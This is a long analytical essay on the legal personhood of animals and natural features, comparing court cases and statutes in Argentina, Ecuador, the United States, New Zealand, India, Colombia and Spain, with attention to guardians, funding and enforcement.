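Courts in Latin America have been more willing to recognize animals as legal persons. Cecilia, a chimpanzee, lived alone in a concrete enclosure at the zoo in Mendoza, Argentina, after her companions died. In November 2016 Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted a habeas corpus petition for her, called her a non-human legal person and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived in April 2017. Mauricio wrote that great apes should have only the rights suited to their species, not all the rights of humans. She based the ruling partly on the public's constitutional right to a healthy environment, not only on Cecilia's interests.

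Estrellita was a woolly monkey in Ecuador who had lived with a librarian for 18 years. Keeping a wild monkey was illegal, and officials seized her in 2019 and took her to a zoo. The librarian filed for habeas corpus to get her back, not knowing that Estrellita had already died there.

Ecuador's Constitutional Court took up the case to set a precedent and ruled in January 2022 that the constitution's rights of nature extend to individual wild animals. It found that the librarian had violated Estrellita's rights by keeping her away from the wild, and that the officials had violated them by moving her without examining her condition and needs. The court didn't think she should have gone back to the librarian. It ordered the environment ministry to write a procedure for such seizures, and told the national ombudsman and legislature to prepare a law on animal rights.

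Cecilia gained a better home, but Estrellita's case could help only other animals. Public bodies bore most of the cost of both rulings. Neither ruling threatened farming, and the Ecuadorian judges expressly accepted that people may eat animals.

### Would a right to liberty disrupt society?

DiFiore, writing for the New York majority, warned that letting an elephant challenge her confinement would have an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society". She argued that if an elephant could sue because she is intelligent and autonomous, a dolphin could too, and perhaps a dog or a pig. Judges would have no clear test for which species qualify, who may speak for them or when a confinement is unjust. Farmers, pet owners, medical researchers and police forces would all have to defend themselves in court, and judges' rulings would displace the carefully designed welfare statutes. DiFiore concluded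 that only a legislature should make such a change.

Wilson answered that one hearing for one elephant is about as small a step as a court can take. A judge would examine each animal's abilities and living conditions, so a claim for an ant would fail at once, and a claim for an elephant in a large safari park might fail too. Courts already limit other rules that could expand without end, such as who may claim damages for the shock of seeing an accident.

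Wilson also had some historical support. In 1772 an English court freed James Somerset, an enslaved man, through habeas corpus. Thousands of other people were enslaved in England, but no rush of petitions followed. Only two people gained their freedom in such cases over the next year, both by settlement. Wilson asked whether anyone would now regret it if more petitions had followed. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an enslaved person needed to find a lawyer, whereas a well-funded charity could file for thousands of animals on its own initiative.

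Wilson's attempt to exclude farm animals and pets is less convincing. Wilson argued that domestic species have evolved to live with people, so confinement suits their nature. That may be true of a dog in a house, but it is hard to believe of a sow. Proposition 12 requires 24 square feet for a sow, about 1/1,800 of Happy's acre. The majority was right that the principle would be difficult to limit to elephants. But that objection depends partly on how many animals suffer in the same way, and it would be odd if a complaint became weaker because more individuals could make it.

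The price studies suggest that protective laws can be tightened with limited disruption. California doubled the space required for hens and raised it by about 70% for sows. Shoppers paid more and some farms shrank or rebuilt, but Californians still eat eggs and pork. An enforceable right to liberty would go much further, because larger cages wouldn't satisfy it. A legislature could choose something between the two, such as allowing only named species to sue, represented by a single public body. It could also phase in the rule, as the EU did with cages.

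Judges often tell campaigners to seek such a law instead of a ruling. Liebman replies that legislators have been no more receptive than judges, and points to the laws in Idaho and Utah that forbid personhood for animals. Liebman urges courts to decide for themselves what the common law requires.

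## Rights of nature that anyone may enforce, 1972 to 2026

American judges have told the supporters of captive elephants to take their case to a legislature. Some lawmakers have already granted rights to rivers, lakes and forests. Ecuador put rights of nature into its constitution in 2008, and dozens of American towns and counties have passed local versions since 2006. Most of these laws follow an open model, which grants nature broad rights and lets any resident, or anyone, sue to enforce them. This model is broader than the one proposed by the law professor who made the idea famous. Ecuadorian judges have used such rights to stop mines, but American judges have struck down the best-known ordinances.

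### Stone's guardian and fund

Christopher Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, proposed legal rights for forests, oceans and rivers. He didn't mean that nobody could cut down a tree, since people have rights too and can still lose a lawsuit. In his sense, a stream would hold rights only if some public authority reviewed actions that threatened it, and if three further conditions were met:

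1. Someone can start a lawsuit on the stream's own behalf.
2. The court counts harm to the stream when it decides on a remedy.
3. The remedy benefits the stream.

The common law met none of these conditions. Suppose a factory does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year, but the landowners downstream lose only $3,000. If cleaner equipment would cost $5,000 a year, the factory saves money by paying the landowners and continuing to pollute. None of the money goes towards repairing the stream.

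Stone wanted courts to appoint guardians for natural objects such as rivers, as they do for adults who can no longer manage their own affairs. An environmental group that thought a river was in danger could apply to be its guardian. The guardian could inspect the river, speak for it at public hearings and sue in its name. A court could remove a guardian that had a conflict of interest. Stone answered the objection that nobody knows what a river needs by saying that he could tell when his lawn needed water with more certainty than the Attorney General could tell when "the United States" wanted to appeal a case.

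Damages would go into a trust fund. The court would base them on the cost of restoration work such as dredging and restocking fish. The guardian would spend the money on repairs and its own fees, and the fund might also compensate people whose crops the river flooded. Stone accepted that full restoration could cost too much. In his example, warm water from a power station threatens a rare sea urchin, and preventing the harm would cost $1 million a year. The company might instead establish a colony of urchins elsewhere.

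Reason's *Should Trees Have Standing?*, a review of the 1974 book version of Stone's article, objected that standing rules exist to keep out people with no real interest in a case. Stone had tried to meet this worry by giving a river a single guardian. A defeat in court would then bind the river, so another group could not bring the same claim under a new name.

### Justice Douglas and Mineral King

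Stone hoped to influence *Sierra Club v. Morton*, which was then before the US Supreme Court. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, was challenging federal approval of a Disney ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sequoia National Forest. In April 1972 the Court ruled against the club by four votes to three. It held that a long-standing interest in conservation did not count as an injury, and that the club had to show that the resort would harm its own members.

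Justice William Douglas cited Stone's article in his dissent and argued that the valley itself should be able to sue, as ships and companies already could. He would have let people with an "intimate relation" to the valley, such as those who hiked or fished there, speak for it without a court appointing them. His proposal was closer to the open model than Stone's was.

The club amended its complaint to mention members who used the valley, and the case continued without a new kind of plaintiff. Disney gave up the resort, and Congress added Mineral King to Sequoia National Park in 1978.

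### American towns and counties

In 2006 the borough of Tamaqua, Pennsylvania, recognised rights of nature in an ordinance against dumping sewage sludge. The Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund, an advocacy group, helped draft it and later helped more than 30 communities in ten states. Many of the ordinances also declared that companies had no constitutional rights within the town or county, which made the ordinances easy to challenge in federal court.

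Mora County, New Mexico, banned companies from extracting oil and gas in 2013. A federal judge struck down the ordinance in 2015, partly because it violated companies' First Amendment rights. Grant Township in Pennsylvania tried to keep a company from injecting drilling waste underground. It lost, and in 2019 a judge ordered it to pay more than $100,000 of the company's legal costs, or roughly $140 for each of the township's about 700 residents.

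The Lake Erie Bill of Rights is the best-documented American case. In August 2014, toxins in the lake made the tap water in Toledo, Ohio, undrinkable for nearly three days. Residents campaigned to add the bill to the city charter, and the amendment won about 60% of 16,215 votes in February 2019. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *This is Not a Close Call* puts turnout at 9%.

The amendment gave the lake and its watershed the right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve". The city or any resident could sue a business or government, wherever it was based, for infringing this right, and offenders faced the maximum fine state law allowed. State permits had no force in Toledo if they conflicted with the amendment.

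Drewes Farms, a partnership that grows crops in four nearby counties, sued the day after the vote, and Ohio later joined its side. Both sides agreed to suspend the amendment until the case ended, so nobody ever enforced it. Judge Jack Zouhary of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio struck it down a year later in *Order Invalidating Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020).

The judge first had to decide whether the farm could sue before anyone had accused it of anything. He ruled that it could, because any resident could take the farm to court for spreading fertilizer, and that made the risk of a suit high enough to count as an injury.

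Zouhary then held that the amendment was unconstitutionally vague. A law is void if ordinary people have to guess what it means. Courts had already struck down a Cincinnati ban on gathering on the sidewalk in a way that annoyed passers-by, and a Michigan township's rule that ice-free water around docks must stay within a "reasonable radius". Zouhary thought the lake's right to flourish was even less clear, since catching fish, planting corn, pulling up weeds or driving a car might all violate it. He added that the lake borders four states and two countries, so a city could not override Ohio law to protect it.

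State legislatures also moved to block rights for nature. In July 2019, while the case was pending, Ohio barred suits on behalf of nature in its courts. Florida forbade local governments to grant rights to nature in 2020. Voters in Orange County, Florida, approved such rights anyway that November, by almost nine to one. A suit brought in the name of two lakes, two streams and a marsh against a housing developer failed in 2022 because of the state law. The nonpersonhood statutes in Idaho and Utah cover nature as well as animals, and Liebman describes them as a backlash against such campaigns.

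### Ecuador's constitution

Ecuador's voters approved a new constitution in 2008, and four of its articles set out the rights of nature:

- Article 71 gives nature, or Pacha Mama, a right to respect for its existence and for the maintenance and regeneration of its life cycles. Any person or community may call on the authorities to enforce this.
- Article 72 gives nature a right to restoration, separate from any compensation owed to people.
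- Article 73 requires the state to restrict activities that may cause extinctions, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles.
- Article 74 lets people benefit from nature's wealth, subject to state regulation.

Another article makes defendants in environmental cases prove that their activity is harmless. The Earth Law Center's *Pacha Mama vs the State* explains that judges had to work out what the rights meant because the wording was so abstract, such as a right to "integral respect".

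The first successful case came in 2011. A provincial government was widening a road near Vilcabamba, in the south, without an environmental study, and dumping the excavated material into the river. Two foreign residents sued on the river's behalf. A provincial court found that the dumping violated nature's rights, and it put the burden of proof on the government. It let the roadwork go ahead but ordered the province to clean up, follow the environment ministry's instructions and apologise. The plaintiffs went back to court in 2012, complaining that the province had not carried out the order. The case set a precedent, but there is little sign that it restored the river.

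### Los Cedros

Los Cedros is a 6,400-hectare cloud forest in northern Ecuador that is home to spider monkeys and spectacled bears. The state declared it a protected forest in 1994. In 2017 the government gave the state mining company, ENAMI, two concessions covering about two-thirds of it. ENAMI and its Canadian partner, Cornerstone, then received an environmental registration to explore for copper and gold. This was the simplest kind of permit, meant for projects with little environmental impact.

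The nearby municipality of Cotacachi sued and lost. In 2019 an appeals court annulled the registration because nobody had consulted the local communities, but it did not rule on the rights of nature. The Constitutional Court of Ecuador then took the case and ruled for the forest by seven votes to two in *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021). It confirmed that the registration and water permits were void, and it banned mining and all other extraction in the forest.

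The rights of nature added the ban. After the 2019 ruling, the companies could have consulted the villages and applied again, but after 2021 they could not apply even with the villages' consent.

*Rights of Nature and the right to a healthy environment* (Grijalva 2025) gives an unusually close account, since Agustín Grijalva was the judge who drafted the ruling. The government and the companies argued for legal certainty, saying that they had followed every procedure and that exploration had done no damage. Some villagers also asked the court to keep the concessions, because mining brought jobs and the companies helped to maintain the roads. The court relied on article 73. The forest had 178 endangered species and supplied the villages' water, and nobody had properly studied what mining would do to either.

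Researchers at New York University visited the forest in 2022 and 2024 and scored compliance with each order from 1 (acting against it) to 5 (full compliance). NYU TERRA Clinic and MOTH Project's *The Impact of the Rights of Nature* (2024) reports these results:

| Order | Who had to act | Score | Position in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the forest and repair any damage | The mining companies | 5 | No mining, and the forest was growing back |
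| Write a management plan with local people | Environment ministry | 4 for content, 3 for participation | Published in November 2022 but almost entirely unimplemented |
| Take all other measures needed to protect the forest | Environment ministry | 2 | None beyond writing the plan |
| Change the permit rules to prevent similar violations | Environment ministry | 2 | No significant change reported |
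| Monitor work on the plan | National ombudsman | 5 | Repeatedly pressed the ministry to act |

The researchers promote rights of nature, so they had a reason to look for success. But the ombudsman's own visits confirmed that the companies had left, and the low scores for the ministry suggest that the researchers did not report only what they hoped to find.

The ban was much easier to enforce than the management plan. Anyone who walks through the forest can see whether a company is drilling, but carrying out a management plan takes staff, money and agreement. A citizens' committee meant to check on the ministry never produced a report because its members disagreed about mining. A small research station that had been there since 1988 did most of the work of guarding the forest, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Are Rights of Nature Working?* The forest has no trust fund of the kind Stone proposed,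 and no guardian with a duty to act for it.

No one can say how much forest the ruling saved, because most exploration projects never become mines. The ruling removed a risk to Los Cedros, but the NYU researchers warn that mining nearby still threatens the forest.

### Other cases and the count so far

By mid-2023, Ecuadorian judges had relied on the rights of nature in 55 decisions (Kauffman and Martin, 2023, *How Ecuador's Courts Are Giving Form and Force to Rights of Nature*). That figure includes decisions whether or not the rights-of-nature claim succeeded, and nobody seems to have counted how many orders the authorities carried out. Luck, reviewing the obstacles since 2008, calls enforcement in the courts "extremely challenging".

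The NYU report cites 493 rights-of-nature initiatives in 44 countries and international bodies, about two-thirds of them approved. The total includes non-binding declarations, so it shows how popular the idea is but not how well it works.

Ecuadorian courts do not always rule for nature. One refused to halt construction of two mining-waste dams because it saw no imminent danger (Kauffman, Haas and colleagues, 2025). In March 2023, however, a provincial court found that the Llurimagua copper project, near Los Cedros, violated both the rights of nature and the communities' right to consultation, according to Re:wild's *Victory in Ecuador*. The judges revoked the environmental licence, but ENAMI can seek approval again if it holds a new consultation and revises its impact study and management plan (Kauffman, Haas and colleagues, 2026).

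Ecuador's voters have sometimes gone further than its courts. In 2023 they voted to block mining in the Chocó Andino, a cloud forest region near Quito, and to stop oil production in part of the Amazon, according to Inside Climate News' *How the Drug War and Energy Transition Are Changing Ecuadorians' Fight For*.

In 2025, however, Ecuador's President Daniel Noboa merged the environment ministry into the ministry that promotes energy and mining. He also asked voters to call an assembly to write a new constitution, which could have removed the rights of nature. Voters rejected the proposal that November by about 62% to 38%, so articles 71 to 74 remain in force.

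### Are the burdens unpredictable?

The main objection to the open model is that vague rights that anyone can enforce leave farmers, miners and governments unable to tell what is legal. Ecuador's experience doesn't support the related fear that the courts will fill up with suits. Fifty-five decisions in almost 15 years is fewer than four a year, in a country of about 18 million people where anyone may sue. That count leaves out projects that companies abandoned or never proposed for fear of a suit.

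The complaint about uncertainty is stronger. ENAMI and Cornerstone had valid permits in 2017 and had lost them for good by 2021. Even Judge Enrique Herrería, who voted with the majority, was uneasy about its reasoning. He warned that the precautionary principle could seem to forbid any activity with unknown effects, when it means that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to protect nature. However, later investors have some guidance, because they know the court gave weight to endangered species, water supplies, missing studies and the forest's protected status.

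Much of the uncertainty for miners in Ecuador also has causes other than rights of nature. In 2025 the government licensed a Canadian company, DPM, to build the Loma Larga gold mine, suspended the project a month later and then revoked the licence. DPM had expected investment of $419 million, according to Mining Weekly's *Ecuador revokes environmental license for Canada's DPM to develop gold project*. Local people had feared for their water, and earlier court rulings against the mine were based on their right to be consulted, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ministry of Environment Water and Ecological Transition protective measure re Loma Larga* shows.

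Codelco, ENAMI's Chilean partner, began its arbitration claim over the Llurimagua mining project in 2021, two years before the court revoked the licence. The claim concerned broken partnership agreements, so the resulting award should not be counted as a cost of rights of nature either. Arbitrators ordered Ecuador to pay about $25 million of the $568 million that Codelco had claimed, according to *Ecuador, Codelco claim victory over Llurimagua mining arbitration*.

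Advocates reply that ordinary permits had already failed, and Los Cedros supports them. The ministry had approved exploration in a protected forest with a permit designed for minor projects, and it later admitted in its own management plan that the concession "demonstrated a lack of responsibility" by the environmental authority. Mining companies could fairly say that they had relied on the permits, but the forest would have had little protection if the permits had been final.

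The reply is also persuasive in Ohio, although the amendment there was badly written. The Chamber of Commerce complained, correctly, that businesses could be sued for practices that complied fully with state and federal law, but those legal practices were a large part of the problem. Manure and fertilizer from farms cause most of Lake Erie's toxic blooms. A 2015 state law restricts spreading them on frozen or waterlogged fields near the lake, so JURIST's *Federal judge rules Lake Erie Bill of Rights unconstitutional* (2020) slightly overstates the case when it describes this runoff as unregulated in Ohio. But federal law exempts most farm runoff from pollution permits.

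Zouhary suggested that Toledo could copy Madison, Wisconsin, which in 2004 restricted fertilizers containing phosphorus and defended its rule in court. A farmer can tell whether a bag contains phosphorus, so such a rule is not vague. However, Madison's rule applied only within the city limits, and most of the fertilizer that reaches Lake Erie comes from fields outside Toledo. Only the state or Congress could have imposed a similar rule on those farms.

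## Rivers and lands with appointed guardians, 2014 to 2026

Ecuador's Los Cedros forest has enforceable rights but no guardian or fund. New Zealand's parliament gave the Whanganui River a guardian and money, and protected nearly every right that other people already had in the river. The result resembles Christopher Stone's 1972 proposal, although its idea of the river comes from Māori customary law. Courts in India and Colombia, and the Spanish parliament, have also combined legal status with guardians, but on quite different terms.

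### What became a person, and what it owns

The Whanganui River flows 290 kilometres from the slopes of Mount Tongariro to the Tasman Sea. New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made Te Awa Tupua a legal person. Te Awa Tupua is "an indivisible and living whole" that consists of the river, its tributaries, connected lakes and wetlands, and the beds beneath them.

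As a legal person, the river owns much less than the law counts as part of it. Parliament gave it the parts of the riverbed that the Crown (the New Zealand state) had owned, along with the Crown's gravel and sand there. Other owners kept their roads, railways, structures and stretches of bed, and can transfer their part of the bed by agreement. Nobody may sell or mortgage the river's land, though the guardian can grant leases of less than 35 years. The river does not own its water or its fish. The parts of the bed that had been in a national park or reserve regained that status at once, and the officials who had managed them kept their powers.

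The guardian is an office called Te Pou Tupua, which two people share. Their appointment works as follows:

1. The iwi (tribes) with interests in the river nominate one person, and the environment minister nominates the other for the Crown.
2. Each side tells the other whom it has in mind and invites comments.
3. The two sides appoint the pair jointly for three years. They can remove a member early only if both agree.

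The guardian must act in the river's interests. It speaks for the river at hearings, acts as its landowner and publishes an annual report. The Auditor-General checks its accounts. Its two members are not personally liable for what they do in good faith. A three-person advisory group, chosen by the iwi and local councils, supports them.

### What officials must consider

The act adds to the duties of officials who make decisions under other laws. A council that writes a regional plan must "recognise and provide for" the river's status and four values listed in the act. One of these values is the connection between the river and its people, which Whanganui Māori express as "I am the River and the River is me". A council that decides an individual application under the Resource Management Act of 1991 has a weaker duty to have "particular regard" to the status and values. In both cases, the council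 must explain in writing how it complied. It may, but doesn't have to, treat the river's status as the deciding factor.

Suppose a farmer applies to pump irrigation water from the Whanganui, and the council opens the application to public comment. The council must inform the guardian and consult it about who will hear the application. The council may also decide that the application affects the guardian. But the guardian has no veto, because the act does not require its consent to the use of water. If the farmer wants to fix the pump to riverbed that the river owns, the guardian may have to agree to the use of the riverbed.

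The act also protects the river if its guardian consents too readily. Planning law normally requires a council to ignore an application's effects on anyone who has approved it in writing, but under the act the council must still consider harm to the river after the guardian has consented.

### The rights that survived

The act preserves private property, Māori customary rights, public access and boating, lawful structures, the rights of state-owned companies, and existing water consents, so a farmer who already had permission to pump water in 2017 could keep pumping.

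The Tongariro power scheme, which has diverted water from the river's headwaters since 1971, could also continue. The Crown admits in the act that it failed to consult Whanganui Māori about the scheme, that this breached the Treaty of Waitangi (the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the Crown), and that the diversion still causes them distress. But the act returns none of the water, and the power company Genesis Energy has a seat on the 17-member group that writes the river's long-term strategy.

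These protections make the law predictable, which the Lake Erie Bill of Rights was not. They also postpone most of the law's effect, because water consents in New Zealand can last up to 35 years and holders do not have to reapply under the new duties until their consents expire.

### A settlement as well as a river law

Whanganui Māori had been seeking control of the river since the nineteenth century. *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, a page by Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles such claims, recounts the main events. River works for a steamer service had destroyed most of their eel weirs by 1891. In 1903 Parliament declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. Whanganui Māori claimed the riverbed in a series of cases that began in 1938 and ended in defeat in 1962. In 1990 they took the claim to the Waitangi Tribunal, which examines breaches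 of the Treaty of Waitangi, and in 2014 they signed a settlement with the Crown.

The settlement had four financial parts, in New Zealand dollars:

| Payment | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Redress to Whanganui Iwi | $81 million, plus interest | 70% |
| Fund for the river, Te Korotete | $30 million | 26% |
| Support for the guardian and its advisers, $200,000 a year for 20 years | $4 million | 3% |
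| Setting up the strategy group and writing the strategy | $430,000 | under 1% |
| **Total before interest** | **$115.43 million** | |

In return for the redress and an apology, Whanganui Iwi gave up all claims about the river that arose from Crown actions before September 1992. The $81 million is therefore compensation for past wrongs. The Crown could have owed it without making the river a person, so it should not count as a cost of the river's legal status. The $4.43 million for the guardian and the strategy is clearly a cost of that status. The $30 million restoration fund is harder to classify, since Parliament could have set one up for a river that was not a legal person.

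The river holds the fund, and anyone with a project that would benefit the river can apply for a competitive grant. The guardian must distribute the Crown's $30 million through these grants, but it may spend the fund's income and any outside donations on its own work. At 4% interest, an untouched fund would earn $1.2 million a year that could pay for scientists or a lawsuit. This is six times the Crown's annual contribution to the guardian.

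### How the river has fared

The new institutions produced their draft strategy almost five years late. The act required it within 18 months of the settlement date, by November 2018. The group released it in September 2023, after four years of work, according to RNZ's *‘This is a reform’* (2023). By July 2024 the iwi had settled on the strategy and were planning a detailed restoration programme with an Australian university, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Whanganui River iwi take next steps to restore Te Awa Tupua* (2024).

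*Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River* (Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink, 2024) is the most useful study of the act in practice. It draws on more than 30 interviews about the strategy group and a project to rebuild the port at the river's mouth. The port work includes dredging, work on the riverbanks and a larger boatbuilding yard. A group of local Māori sub-tribes oversees how the project applies the act, and all staff and contractors learn the river's four values. The project aims to restore the river's former abundance, which goes beyond the planning law standard of avoiding, remedying or mitigating harm. Cribb and colleagues conclude that personhood matters less than the authority the act has given to Māori law and local communities.

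The study shows that people make decisions differently, but it does not show that the water is cleaner. The iwi's settlement trust, which has a stake in the act's success, also supported the study. Other evidence is sparse. Ireland (2021), in *Legal personhood of the Whanganui Awa*, found no earlier research on the act's practical effects four years after it passed. In July 2026 a researcher from Yale was still collecting accounts of the act's impact, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River's legal personhood* (2026).

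The river is still muddy. The Department of Conservation describes high levels of suspended sediment, and in November 2024 local Māori, landowners and researchers met to discuss solutions. KSL TV's *New Zealand river’s personhood status offers hope to Māori, against river’s degradation* attributes the mud to erosion from farmland that used to be forest, and reports that the lamprey have gone from the river mouth. The problem is hard for the guardian to fix because the soil comes from hillsides that the river does not own. The guardian can argue for stricter rules and pay for tree planting, but it cannot order a farmer to plant trees. Even successful planting would take years to clear the water, so the mud is little evidence of whether the act will eventually work.

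In *The limits of legal personhood* (Simon, 2026), Hemopereki Simon makes a more basic objection, that the act celebrates Māori ideas but leaves the final decisions with the state. He argues that real change would return authority over land and water to Māori. The text of the act supports much of this. A minister nominates one of the two people who serve as guardian, councils keep their discretion, and the power scheme can still use the river's water. But Cribb and colleagues describe real influence at the port, and local councils hold only four of the 17 seats on the strategy group. Māori now have a larger part in decisions about the river, but they cannot make those decisions alone.

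### A forest that owns itself, and a mountain

Te Urewera, a large forest in New Zealand's North Island, gained legal personhood before the Whanganui River did. It had been a national park since 1954, and on July 27, 2014 it became a legal entity with all the rights and duties of a person. Ruru's *Tūhoe-Crown settlement* (2014) called the reform legally revolutionary. New Zealand Parliament's *Te Urewera–Tūhoe Bill* (2013) said the land would "effectively own itself" and compared its legal identity to a company's.

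A board acts for Te Urewera. According to the NZ Herald, six of its nine members represent Tūhoe, the people whose homeland it is, and three represent the Crown, so Māori have a majority that they lack in the Whanganui's guardian. Environment Guide's *Te Urewera Act* notes that the board is responsible for the forest's liabilities, except for local property taxes, fire levies and contaminated land.

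Te Urewera is the best evidence of what can happen when a guardian acts wrongly. In 2022 the board decided to demolish 43 huts that walkers and hunters used, although the Crown still owned them. Franks Ogilvie's *Case brief* explains that the law allowed demolition only under an annual plan, and that there was none for that year or the year before because the Crown and the Tūhoe authority, Te Uru Taumatua, had disagreed. Wharenui Tuna, a local Māori man who had used the huts since childhood, took the board, the authority and the Crown to court.

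In November 2022 Tuna won an order pausing the demolition until the judge decided the case, but at least ten more huts then burned down. Te Uru Taumatua denied responsibility. In December 2023 Justice Matthew Downs ruled that the board had acted unlawfully and had failed in its duty to preserve the forest's ecosystems, according to Te Ao Māori News' *High Court condemns 29 Te Urewera huts burnt down as unlawful* (2023). Later, when the huts had already gone, the court declared the decisions unlawful but refused to impose stronger orders, as the board reported in Scoop's *Te Urewera Board And Tūhoe Look To The Future After Court Resolution*.

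Tuna used judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging public decisions, so he did not need to sue in the forest's name. It gave him a way to hold the guardian to its own statute, but it was too slow to save the huts.

The Te Urewera arrangement continued despite the disagreement over the huts. A settlement with another iwi in September 2026 added about 12,000 hectares to Te Urewera and paid the iwi $24 million, according to the New Zealand Government's *Crown settles with Ngāti Ruapani mai Waikaremoana* (2026).

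In 2025 Taranaki Maunga, a volcano on the west coast of the North Island, became the third natural feature in New Zealand to be made a legal person. It and the surrounding peaks can own property and have someone defend them in court, and they now own the former Egmont National Park (RNZ, 2025). Iwi and the Crown appoint equal numbers of members to the body that speaks for the mountain, according to the *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025* (FAO).

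All three laws settle Māori claims, which helps explain why they are both generous and cautious. Each gives land to the place itself, so the Crown could return control without transferring a popular park or river to one group of citizens. None recognizes rights for New Zealand's rivers and mountains in general, and the country's other rivers have no such status.

### The Ganges and Yamuna: a person with no budget

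On March 20, 2017, the day the Whanganui act became law, the Uttarakhand High Court in northern India declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries legal persons. The case had begun as a dispute over illegal building beside a canal. The judges reasoned that Hindus worship both rivers, that Indian law already treats a temple deity as a person, and that severe pollution justified an extraordinary remedy.

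The court gave the rivers the rights, duties and liabilities of a living person. It appointed three guardians to act as parents would for a child: the head of the national programme to clean the Ganges, the state's most senior civil servant and its chief lawyer. Ten days later, the same judges extended legal personhood to glaciers, lakes, forests and the air.

Nobody had worked out what the officials were supposed to do. The Uttarakhand government appealed, asking whether the family of someone who drowned in a flood could sue the state's senior civil servant for damages, and whether the state would have to pay. It also pointed out that both rivers run through other states, where Uttarakhand's officials have no authority. The Supreme Court of India suspended the ruling on July 7, 2017, less than four months after it was made.

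The question about floods had some merit, because if a river has the liabilities of a person but no property, it cannot pay damages, and flood victims will look for someone else to pay. A court would probably have rejected most flood claims anyway, because a natural flood is not usually anybody's fault. But the judges had not explained when a river would owe money or where the money would come from. They had also chosen guardians who worked for governments that helped to cause the pollution, so a guardian who sued over untreated sewage in the Ganges might have had to sue the state that employed him.

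### The Atrato: guardians without control of the agencies

The Atrato flows through Chocó, one of the poorest regions of Colombia, where most people are Black or Indigenous. Illegal gold miners dredge the riverbed and use mercury, which contaminates the fish that people eat. Community groups sued many government bodies for failing to stop the mining. In November 2016 Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that the state had violated the residents' rights to life, health, water and food, and that the river itself was a subject of rights.

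The court ordered the government and the communities to choose representatives for the river. The president gave the state's role to the environment ministry. The communities chose seven women and seven men as guardians, two for each of seven local organisations.

The court ordered ministries and regional bodies, not the guardians, to remove the pollution, end illegal mining, restore local food supplies and measure people's exposure to mercury. It set deadlines and told national oversight bodies to monitor the work. This made sense because volunteers can't arrest miners or treat contaminated water. But the cleanup then depended on agencies that had already failed, in a region where armed groups profit from gold mining. The agencies missed deadlines, and illegal dredging continued for years after the ruling.

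The community guardians received no fund comparable to Te Korotete. They can speak publicly, attend meetings and report non-compliance to the court. These powers are useful when an official is slow, but weak when nobody controls the territory. The ruling still gave the residents a permanent role in negotiations that had previously gone on without them, which an ordinary environmental case might not have done.

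### The Mar Menor: guardians and a right for anyone to sue

The Mar Menor is a saltwater lagoon of about 135 square kilometres in southeastern Spain. Fertilizer from nearby farms feeds algae, which use up the oxygen, and tonnes of dead fish and crustaceans washed ashore in 2019 and 2021. Teresa Vicente, a law professor at the University of Murcia, led a campaign to give the lagoon rights. More than 639,000 people signed, exceeding the 500,000 needed to put a citizens' bill before parliament. Parliament passed the bill as Law 19/2022 in September 2022.

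The law makes a legal person of the lagoon and its drainage basin. It creates three bodies:

- a committee of 13 representatives, with three from the national government, three from the region and seven from local communities
- a monitoring commission of guardians, drawn from the surrounding towns and from groups such as farmers, fishers and environmentalists
- a scientific committee, which advises on the lagoon's condition and how to restore it

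Any person or organisation may also sue in the lagoon's name, and a plaintiff who wins can recover the whole cost of the case, including lawyers and expert witnesses. This makes the right to sue more useful, because an environmental case can require expensive evidence about where the pollution came from. A plaintiff who loses is not entitled to recover these costs, which gives people some reason not to bring weak cases.

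The right-wing party Vox challenged the law, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in November 2024 by seven votes to five. The majority held that the constitution's article on the environment lets parliament move from protecting nature only for people's benefit towards a moderate form of protecting nature for its own sake. The dissenting judges thought the constitution protects the environment as something people need and enjoy. They also objected that the law was too vague about what the lagoon's rights require.

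The dissenters' worry about vagueness resembles a federal judge's reason for striking down Toledo's lake amendment. Spain's law has the advantage of not conflicting with a higher government's laws, because parliament passed it for a lagoon within one country. But its central rights are just as broad. The lagoon has a right to exist and evolve naturally, and officials must stop activities that endanger it. Farmers won't know how much fertilizer the law allows until regulators and courts apply it to particular cases.

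The government did not issue detailed rules for the three bodies until February 2025, more than two years after the law passed. By then, prosecutors were already pursuing farms and companies over illegal discharges of salty, nitrate-rich water. The new law lets the lagoon take part in pollution cases through a representative, but the duties enforced in those prosecutions come from older criminal and environmental law.

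### Who can sue, who pays and whose rights survive

The four designs differ most in the features that determine their cost:

| | Who may act in its name? | Does the guardian have money? | Can it be liable? | What happens to existing rights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whanganui | The two-person guardian | Yes, annual support and income from a $30 million fund | Yes, with exceptions for old pollution, structures and activities | The act expressly preserves them |
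| Ganges and Yamuna (suspended) | Three officials | No separate budget | Yes, without stated limits | The court did not say |
| Atrato | The ministry and community guardians | No dedicated fund | The ruling gave it rights, not debts | The main orders target illegal mining |
| Mar Menor | Anyone, as well as its representatives | No fund of its own, but winners recover their costs | The law gives it rights, not debts | Officials must stop activities that endanger it |

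Appointing a single guardian keeps volunteers from competing for the role, but that guardian may do nothing. The Whanganui River's guardian might avoid a dispute with the Crown, which nominates one of its members and contributes to its budget. Residents could still use ordinary planning law, and the iwi's trustees have their own right to a hearing on anything that affects the river. In the Ganges case, all three guardians were officials, so the risk of inaction was much greater. Spain lets anyone sue, which is the strongest protection against a passive guardian but also exposes farmers to the most potential plaintiffs.

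New Zealand also dealt most carefully with liability. The Crown remains responsible for contamination it caused or allowed while it held the riverbed. If the guardian incurs a debt over this land that it cannot pay, it must notify the iwi's trustees and two ministers, who may agree to help but do not have to, so a creditor could still go unpaid. The act's list of exceptions does not include floods, but a claimant would have to show that the river or its guardian had breached a legal duty. Colombia and Spain avoided the problem by giving the river and the lagoon rights without corresponding liabilities, which is simpler when the entity runs no business and signs few contracts.

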